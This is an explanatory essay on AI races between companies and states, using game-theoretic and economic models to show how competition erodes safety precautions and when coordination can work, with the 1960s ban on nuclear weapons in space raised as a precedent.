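# AI races and coordination: whether competing states and companies can reach transformative AI cooperatively, and what the ban on nuclear weapons in space shows

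## What an AI race is and what coordination would mean

An AI race is a competition in which each developer gains from being first and can move faster by accepting more risk. The developers may be companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or states, above all the United States and China. Any of them can improve its chance of being first by cutting safety tests short, or by training a stronger system before it knows how to control the last one. When all of them do this, nobody's chance improves much, and everybody runs more risk than they would have accepted under a common rule that limited speed or risk for every developer. Coordination is any arrangement, tacit or agreed, by which rivals limit speed or risk because they expect the others to do the same.

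Transformative AI, one of several names for what the developers are racing towards, is AI whose effect on the economy and on power is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave an early version of this definition in 2016, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote in 2018 of AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four such definitions and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, because it remains unclear what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of. Defining AI by its effects also makes it hard to write rules in advance, because nobody can be sure a system meets the definition until the effects have arrived.

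Most writing on AI races uses narrower terms than transformative AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance on nearly all such tasks. The choice of term affects the argument. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the industrial revolution did, other states could probably keep rough military parity with the leader. The leader would then lack a decisive advantage, which is a lead large enough to overpower or dictate terms to all rivals. Conclusions about a race to superintelligence therefore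 apply to transformative AI only to the extent that being first would be about as valuable.

### Arms races, technology races and ordinary competition

In an arms race, rivals build up in response to each other, with no fixed end point. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, an idea that the political scientist John Herz named in 1950 and Robert Jervis developed in 1978. A state arms to make itself safer. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence or attack, so it arms too. Both end up poorer and less safe, although neither wanted a fight. Abraham and colleagues note that this happens especially when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike. AI fits this description fairly well, because a system that can find software flaws to repair them can also find them to break in.

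A technology race has a finishing line and a prize for crossing it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that countries compete over economic output but are not in a "GDP race", because no level of output ends the contest. The only finishing line they can identify for AI is a decisive advantage. They count an actor as racing only if its decisions about advanced AI aim primarily at getting there before others. By that standard, they judged in mid-2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little at the frontier, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many leading models were free to download. Under the broader definition, a race requires only that being first brings a reward and that taking more risk speeds up development, so a developer can be in a race well before its government thinks of it as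 one.

In ordinary commercial competition, several companies can succeed. A company that releases its product second loses some revenue but stays independent, and customers may well prefer the later product. Such competition becomes an AI race when a company can move faster by taking risks that fall partly on other people.

The same laboratory can be in all of these races at once, competing for customers while its government treats its models as a strategic asset. Abraham and colleagues describe overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. These races need different remedies. A fine that would restrain a company seeking market share would not deter a state that believes its survival is at stake.

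### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

Game theory describes such situations by listing what each player can do and what each gets from every combination of choices. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would have preferred the other shop. A game can have more than one equilibrium, and an equilibrium, though stable, need not be the best outcome available.

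Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose to race or hold back without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who consider the order of the numbers important but not their exact size. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each side would gain by breaking it. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does best by racing alone, second best if both hold back, third best if both race, and worst by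 holding back alone. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it after a story of two suspects interrogated separately.

If the reward for racing while the other developer holds back falls from 4 to 2, A should still race if B races. But if B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium alongside mutual racing, and both developers prefer mutual restraint. This is the stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if he doubts the other will stay at his post.

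One reason the payoff from racing against a cautious rival might fall is that winning may be worth less than it seems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a lead may not last long enough for the leader to dominate anyone, since rivals can steal a model or sabotage the project building it. However, they lower the payoff only to 3, which makes racing against a cautious rival no better or worse than holding back.

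The other reason is that racing endangers the racer itself. Suppose racing carries a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that strikes both developers, and both score the disaster at −16. A lone racer then expects 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−16) = 2. The same disaster also lowers the payoffs for mutual racing and for holding back alone, to −0.7 and −1.6, but the ranking is still that of a stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on a discussion forum, works through the general case and finds that the worse the disaster is relative to the prize, the smaller the chance of disaster needed to turn the dilemma into a stag hunt.

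The difference matters because trust in B can be enough to make holding back A's better choice, but only in the second game. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. With the original payoffs, A expects 3*p* from holding back and 1 + 3*p* from racing, so A does better to race whatever *p* is. With the changed payoff, A expects only 1 + *p* from racing and does better to hold back once *p* exceeds one half.

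How much trust a stag hunt requires depends on the other payoffs in the table. Katzke and Futerman value mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1 and holding back alone at 0. With these values, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. They conclude that cooperation could last even if checks on compliance were far from perfect. But an official who expects a victorious rival to end the country's independence might value holding back alone at −20, which raises the required chance to about 72 per cent. The forum essay is right that fear of losing cannot by itself turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear can make cooperation very hard to achieve. The security dilemma adds to the difficulty, because a precaution that looks from outside like an attempt to race ahead makes the rival think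 the state is less likely to hold back.

For two evenly matched countries, Abraham and colleagues put the border between the games into one inequality. Let *F* be the value of arriving first, *S* the value of arriving second, *x* the chance that a cautious country still beats an accelerating one, and *c* the cost that reckless development imposes on both. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

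(0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*) > *c*

and a stag hunt when the left side is smaller than *c*. The left side is what a country gains, before counting the danger, by being the only one to accelerate. If first place is worth 10, second place 2, and the cautious country keeps a one-in-four chance, that gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2, and any shared cost above 2 makes mutual restraint stable. (Fuller models of the race add choices about how much safety to buy.)

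Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) match races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a test of how AI models choose in strategic scenarios. Katzke and Futerman hold that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, because anything powerful enough to overwhelm a rival's military would also threaten its maker. Much of this disagreement is about how large the danger is, which game theory cannot determine.

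There may also be no dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both act unsafely earn 2 each per round, while two safe players earn 1 each. Game theorists call this ranking Deadlock. Both sides prefer mutual racing, so a pact of restraint would leave them worse off. The risk of disaster, which builds up over the whole game, can reverse the ranking. Two safe players expect a total of 59 each, and two unsafe players expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so mutual safety is better once the chance of disaster passes about 13 per cent. These figures come from an invented game, but someone who thinks the real danger is small can consistently deny that there is anything to coordinate about.

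In all these tables, the two sides are equals and see the same stakes. Roussel and colleagues also find conditions under which the leader prefers to pause but the laggard prefers to race, because it sees its one chance to overtake. Differences in belief can also lead to a race. If A thinks it is in a stag hunt but knows that B thinks racing is better whatever A does, A should expect B to race, and so should race too.

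### Forms of coordination

The loosest form of coordination is tacit restraint, in which each developer holds back because it sees the others doing so, without any promises. This can last in a stag hunt, where no developer gains by abandoning restraint while the others maintain it. Industry arrangements make the expectation explicit, as when companies adopt a shared testing standard or pledge to match one another's precautions. A company that breaks a public pledge damages its reputation. Katzke and Futerman consider this a fairly weak commitment, and they doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake.

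National regulation is stronger because a government can punish. In the table above, a penalty of 2 for racing would lower the payoff from racing alone to 2 and from mutual racing to −1, so holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival does. But the penalty reaches only developers under that government. If A is subject to it and B is not, A holds back, B races, and A gets 0 to B's 4. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard beyond a sovereign state's borders. It adds that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

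A treaty can set a common rule for several states, but there is no higher authority to fine those that break it. The parties therefore need verification, a way to check that the others comply, and perhaps enforcement as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which gives each party information about the others, from enforcement, which makes cheating less worthwhile. Good information may be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma a state could gain by cheating even if it knew for certain that its rival was complying.

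A developer that slows down regardless of what its rivals do is not coordinating with them, because its choice does not depend on what it expects them to do.

### Two readings of the question

Asking whether transformative AI can come about without coordination may mean asking whether it can arrive at all. Little in the theory of races suggests that it cannot. Abraham and colleagues assume in their basic model that one of the two countries builds AGI whatever strategies they choose, and competition is one of the things that speed up its arrival. Rivalry could prevent arrival mainly through conflict, if a state that feared a decisive advantage attacked its rival's data centres or chip plants. Even then, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a delay rather than a permanent halt, because better algorithms and hardware would eventually make the largest data centres unnecessary.

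The harder question is whether transformative AI can arrive safely without coordination. "Safely" can mean without a catastrophe, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define as an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. The answer can then only be a probability. A race with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would probably end well, but that would not show that the risk had been worth taking.

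On this second question, those who favour racing have a serious argument that slowing down would also slow safety research, because researchers learn how to make AI safe partly by studying capable systems and may soon hand much of the work to them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a test for dangerous behaviour is of little use if competition prevents the developer from stopping when the test comes back positive. They add that a system that does exactly what its makers intend could still serve a tyrant, or lead a rival that saw it coming to start a preventive war.

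Between 1963 and 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to station nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction in outer space. The agreement comes up in debates about AI because two hostile superpowers, in the middle of an arms race, gave up a military option before either had taken it. Rivals in AI might do something similar if the conditions that made restraint possible in space also hold for AI.

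## Why competitors trade safety for speed

The payoff tables above gave each developer two options, to race or to hold back. In practice, developers choose how much safety to trade for speed. A company can spend three months testing an AI system or three weeks, and it can devote more or less of its computing power to learning how to control what it builds. Economists and political scientists have modeled this range of choices to work out how far competition leads all developers to cut back on safety.

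### A race in which teams can cut corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that much of the later work builds on. The paper first appeared as a report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, then in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions, because no other team switches its AI on.

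Since safety can change a score by at most 1, μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, a weak team will rarely catch a strong one by being reckless, but at 0.1 the winner depends almost entirely on how reckless each team is.

The last parameter is enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds a rival succeeding. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so it does not care who wins when *e* = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

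Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then face the same decision, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε.

- The cut raises its score by ε and its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and letting an equally careful rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra chance of winning is worth the difference, *se*. The expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
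- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. The expected cost is ε/*n*.

As long as the gain is larger, teams keep cutting. Each round of cuts makes winning worth less, because the winner's AI is less safe, and the cutting stops when *se*/μ = 1/*n*. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = μ/(*en*)

The level of safety is μ/(*en*), where μ is the importance of skill, *e* is enmity, and *n* is the number of teams. If this value is 1 or more, no team cuts corners. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*).

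A team has less reason to take precautions when it has more rivals. A team with four rivals is less likely to win than a team with one, so its own missing precautions are less likely to matter. With μ = 1.5 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 per cent risk of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.3, which raises the risk to 70 per cent.

### Why knowing more can make the race worse

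If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, it can adjust its safety to its strength. Armstrong and colleagues find that a team with capability *x* chooses

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

up to the maximum of 1. For two teams at full enmity, safety is simply half of capability. Weak teams cut the most, because they have little else to compete with, while a strong team expects to be ahead and can afford to be careful. With μ = 1.5, even the ablest possible team chooses 0.75, which is what every team would have chosen in ignorance. All the others choose less. When μ is no larger than *en* − *e* + 1, averaging over the possible winners gives a disaster risk of

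1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*ne* − *e* + 1))

which comes to 50 per cent in the two-team example, twice the risk when nobody knew anything.

If everyone's capability is public, what matters is the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. Say the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so a win would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, and this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting its rival to gamble. A leader with a gap of 0.3 over a bitter rival therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. The average over all possible gaps, when μ is at least as large as *e*, is

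1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ)

or about 52 per cent for two teams at full enmity. The table gives the risk of disaster at μ = 1.5 for three kinds of race.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

In the table, less enmity lowers the risk at every level of knowledge, and ignorance is safest at every level of enmity. Two bitter rivals are slightly safer when their capabilities are private than when they are public, but the reverse is true for two milder rivals.

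These small differences grow when skill matters more. At μ = 5, two teams at full enmity run no risk if neither knows any team's capability, a risk of about 5 per cent if each knows only its own, and about 19 per cent if both know both. When capabilities are private, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, even a very strong team takes risks if the runner-up is close behind, which happens much more often than every team being weak.

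The rule that more teams mean more risk also has an exception. At μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, teams that know only their own capability run a risk of 3 per cent if there are two of them and about 1.3 per cent if there are five, because a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest merging teams, building trust between them and steering research towards methods where recklessness gives less of an advantage. They add that keeping capabilities secret might help where enmity is high, although secrecy could make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. This is a serious difficulty for coordination, since rivals can hardly check that each has slowed down without learning how far each has got. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, so they can use information only to compete.

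It is unclear which column describes AI. In 2013 the three researchers thought the ignorance column was close to the truth, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That seems a poor description now, because developers publish test scores and try one another's products. They have a fair idea of who is ahead, though not of what a rival has yet to release.

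The model is also very simple, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other. Each chooses its safety level once, for the whole race, so it cannot become more careful if a test shows its system is dangerous, or slow down if a rival does.

### How much a small lead is worth

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the highest score wins for certain. Research is seldom so predictable, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version two states compete, each with a performance level *k*, which is again capability minus safety. The chance that state 1 wins is

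exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a small lead turns into victory. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1 and 88 per cent of the time when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the more a small lead affects who wins, the more a state gains by cutting safety precautions to get one. Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for states to see each other's capabilities. If they find that they are far apart, the one behind has little to gain from recklessness, but if they find that they are nearly level, both may cut precautions to get ahead. The calming effect of seeing a wide gap is stronger in indecisive races, so openness is safer than secrecy there. In a simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues,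 with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy once decisiveness (*m*) exceeds 6.

This is an important correction to the earlier result, because openness now helps in many races between bitter rivals. Openness may also add only modest danger in very decisive races. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues describe the extreme case of unlimited decisiveness, and at the values used in that simulation they give a risk of about 49.5 per cent whether capabilities are public or private.

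Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but offered no proof. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States began building intercontinental missiles as fast as it could. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the build-up might not have happened if the Soviet Union had shared its real numbers. In the satellite race, openness increased the pressure to compete. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly, the Americans saw that they were close behind, and a programme that President Eisenhower had been content to run slowly became urgent.

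The cases fit the model well, perhaps because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked one for each combination of gap size (large or small) and knowledge (public or private). They do not show how often other races have followed the same pattern. The missile race is also an imperfect match, because its danger came from the build-up of weapons, whereas the disaster in the model is an accident caused by the technology itself.

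The atomic bomb is a better fit. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, nobody could say what extra effort would achieve, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk and the American government was spending heavily. In 1945 it went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and calculations had made that seem improbable but not impossible. If AI developers come to believe that a given amount of computing power will reliably produce a given improvement, they too will see their race as more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype alone about rapid and certain progress can add to the risk.

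Emery-Xu and colleagues also change the model so that the loser can cause a disaster, as well as the winner. This is closer to AI, where the companies in second and third place train and release powerful systems too. When the loser's precautions also affect the risk, both sides take fewer of them, because each bears all the delay from its own precautions while part of the benefit depends on what its rival does.

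A laggard's behavior seems to depend on what it expects to happen if it loses. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, the laggard holds back from a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the two states are only moderately hostile or that the laggard is not very capable. People may be less patient, since players in the game described earlier from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* took more risks once they had fallen behind.

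### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Safety and speed compete for money and computing power as well as time. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between the two. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe. In their model, when the same total resources are divided among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

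When there are more than a certain number of firms, they all race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains that if other firms are racing, a catastrophe will hit a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

For example, suppose a firm values its own success at 10, a rival's success at 0 and doom at −20. If it stays out, its only rival will build AGI with a 35 per cent chance of doom, which gives the firm an expected value of −7. If it joins, the chance of doom rises to 40 per cent, but the firm has an even chance of being first, so its expected value is 0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = −5. Joining is the better choice for the firm even though it makes the world more dangerous and the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. This may explain why the heads of some AI companies warn of catastrophe and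 ask for regulation while they spend billions on going faster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that a rule that binds everyone would relieve each firm of the pressure from the others.

The number of firms also determines whether restricting computing power helps. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they raise the risk of doom only when there are many firms. When there are few, each spends part of the extra resources on safety, and the risk falls. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few developers, which roughly describes frontier AI.

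Adding competitors does not increase the danger in every model. Polborn (2025) found that the danger comes from having at least two, and that further players make the race less reckless. All the players in that model end up at the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, and whether a given level can last depends only on the most reckless player. So there is good theoretical support for expecting two competitors to be more dangerous than one, but less for expecting five to be more dangerous than three. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a merger looks good partly because the risk figure covers only accidents, and not what a sole winner might do to everyone else with its power.

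### Putting months on the race

None of these models gives a speed in months. Gan's working paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) attempts to give one. In its model, three AI labs pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) doubles every six months. The lab gives 5 per cent of its compute to safety research, chooses how much to give to capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. If half goes to capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

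The danger is measured as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that none has occurred yet. Part of the hazard comes from using a powerful model, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both, and a year of it reduces all later hazard to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. A lab that goes slowly is therefore better prepared for each new level of capability, but it is also exposed for longer to the danger of the models it already has.

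In Gan's model, three AI labs have two reasons to go faster than is good for them. The first is that they are competing for a commercial prize. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning when they are level, but a lab that is a year ahead of the other two has a 55 per cent chance. If all three speed up by the same amount, their chances stay the same. The second reason, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but each lab counts only its own loss when deciding whether to speed up.

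To combine the two, Gan works out how much safety an extra month of delay must buy before a lab will accept it. Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint profits would accept another month if it lowered cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, which is the monthly discount rate *r*, or the cost of having to wait for profits. A racing lab demands

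*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of labs, κ is the strength of the contest and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With *N* = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this is 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083. A racing lab therefore turns down a month's delay unless it buys 33 times as much safety as the common rule would require.

In Gan's main scenario, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 5.8 per cent.

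The time to completion follows from one formula. If *x* is the share of compute that goes to capability research, the takeoff period *T*, in months, satisfies

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

The square root reflects Gan's assumption of diminishing returns, under which four times the compute only doubles the pace of research. The powers of two reflect the growth of compute, which on this assumption doubles research capacity every year. At *x* = 0.5 the formula gives back 18 months. If a lab halves its share to 0.25, the square root is 1.414 and the bracket is 1.828, so the right-hand side is 3.586 and *T* is 22.1 months. Halving the research share delays the lab by only about four months, because a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

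For the same reason, a long delay requires an extreme cut. Putting *T* = 69 into the formula gives a research share of 0.06 per cent, less than 1/800 of the racing share. A cut that large is closer to a moratorium than a slowdown. Labs under such a rule would take about 58 months to reach the amount of compute that a racing lab puts into capability research on its first day. By the end, their data centres would have grown almost 2,900-fold, with some 95 per cent of that capacity serving customers. Gan takes the growth of compute as given, but investors seem unlikely to pay for it while the models barely improve. Inspectors would also have to detect a lab diverting even a fraction of 1 per cent of its compute to forbidden research.

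Nearly all of the delay also comes while the systems are still fairly weak. In Gan's equations, capability reaches the halfway point at about 15 months in the race and about 64 months under the common rule. The second half, which accounts for three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the race, then takes a little under five months instead of three. The extra time therefore helps only if what researchers learn from weak systems also works on much stronger ones. Gan's scenario assumes that it does, because safety knowledge builds up at the same rate whatever the capability of the models. The result depends on this assumption, which anyone who thinks researchers need powerful systems to study will dispute. With no safety learning at all, the labs in the model would not slow down either in the race or under the common rule, because delay would only prolong exposure to the hazard.

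A less drastic rule, which is easier to imagine, would let the labs delay completion by at most 12 months. The best common share is then 7.7 per cent, and the takeoff period lasts 30 months. The chance of catastrophe is 47 per cent, far below 75 per cent but still far above 5.8 per cent.

### How far to trust the numbers

These figures describe a scenario, and Gan does not present them as estimates. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which chose them by judgement. The 50 per cent for research is also an assumption. Gan set the strength of the contest so that labs would race at that speed, so the speed is not a finding of his model.

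The contest and the hazard externality magnify each other, which limits what Gan's model can show about the causes of racing. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39 per cent. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap in the main scenario. That share falls to 44 per cent when Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 per cent.

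At that lower level of danger, the common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 3.8 per cent, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 per cent, the model no longer fits its own assumptions, because discounting and the hazard externality would push labs past the 50 per cent share even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give a median chance of catastrophe of 5 to 10 per cent, which is below that limit. Gan replies that a takeoff at full speed should be riskier than AI in general, which is reasonable but hard to check.

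The direction of the result is more robust. Gan finds that racing labs move faster than labs under a common rule when a full-speed takeoff takes anywhere from 9 to 36 months. He also finds that the danger grows with the number of labs. Two labs put 11 per cent of their compute into capability research and run a 53 per cent risk, while four or five put in everything not reserved for safety and run an 81 per cent risk. Each new lab in Gan's model brings its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divided a fixed total, but both papers reach the same conclusion.

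### Audits, open publication and restraint by one lab

Most safety policy aims to make developers more careful but does not try to slow them down. Gan tests this approach by making every lab spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent, but the labs put all their remaining compute into capability research. With the same safety share under a common rule, the chance would fall to 4.1 per cent. If regulators instead made safety research more productive, racing labs would again speed up, which would cancel roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit.

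Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six American companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each lab gains as much as before from going faster, and in the model the accord does not slow the race. It could still make the race safer, but how much safer depends on whether audits lead companies to do more for safety, which the model does not cover. Gan treats the safety share as a fixed input, so the labs in his model can leave less time for safety research but cannot skimp on it in the way that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model skimp on precautions.

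Open publication would end the contest, because no lab could get ahead if every lab published all its capability findings immediately. Each lab's research would also move all the labs forward together. A lab considering another experiment would therefore weigh the small amount of time it gained against the small amount it added to the shared hazard, in the same proportion as under a common rule. Gan concludes that the labs would slow to the coordinated pace without anyone telling them to.

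This result is compatible with the finding that bitter rivals should hide their capabilities, because the two models share different information. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams learn how strong their rivals are and can still pull ahead by cutting corners. In Gan's model, teams receive everything their rivals know, so cutting corners gains them no lead. Gan makes clear that this is an ideal case. Real companies publish late and keep much of their research private, and either practice would restart the race. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who would have access to the published findings.

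One lab acting alone achieves much less. If a single lab cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 per cent. This achieves 27 per cent of the improvement the common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect that if one firm convincingly commits to caution, its competitors will slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, where *N* is the number of labs, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab would be worth without it, and by speeding up if it is less. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be more than three times as large, and with four, more than eight times, so the case for setting an example weakens quickly as the number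 of labs grows.

A promise by all three labs to adopt the common pace would not last in this model either, because each would gain by speeding up again, and a lab that did so secretly would improve its odds of winning the prize. (Gan covers detection and response in a companion paper on agreements between countries.) But each lab in the model chooses its research share at the start and cannot change it, so it cannot match a rival's restraint or punish a rival that breaks its promise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, lets two firms change their pace during the race.

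## When rivals slow down without an agreement

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so pausing does not reduce it. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1, that the firms cannot influence. There is no risk of disaster while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a risk that may grow with the gap, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

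In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves. If the firms' capabilities are *A*₁ and *A*₂, firm 1 earns exp(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂) a year, where α measures how much its own progress adds to profit and β how much its rival's progress takes away. They assume that α is larger than β, so both firms' profits rise if they advance together. Both firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

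The two economists compare racing, in which a firm goes at full speed whatever happens, with pacing, in which it develops more slowly than it could so that safety work can keep up. When two pacing firms are level, they go at full speed until they reach the safety threshold and then advance along it at speed *g*. If they are already somewhat above the threshold, they stop until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it goes at full speed. The leader may also do so for a time, but then it slows or stops until its rival draws level.

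The firm behind should sprint. The hazard depends only on the frontier, so a follower that slows down makes nobody safer. Only the leader can reduce the danger by itself, but it has to give up its lead to do so. It will slow down only if it expects the follower to keep to the safe pace after catching up.

Of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, and only pacing is one when the hazard is high. At hazard levels in between, both are equilibria.

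### How much danger it takes

Suppose *r* is 10 per cent a year, profits grow by 5 per cent a year when both firms go at full speed (so α − β = 0.05), and *g* is 0.5. Two firms that pace together run no risk, and their profits grow at half the full rate. The value of each firm, as a multiple of its current annual profit, is

1/(0.10 − 0.5 × 0.05) = 13.3

Now let the firms race, and suppose for simplicity that the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. It works like an addition to the discount rate, because next year's profit arrives only if there is no disaster first. Each firm is then worth

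1/(0.10 − 0.05 + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ)

The two values are equal when λ is 0.025. Pacing therefore pays both firms more once the hazard exceeds 2.5 per cent a year.

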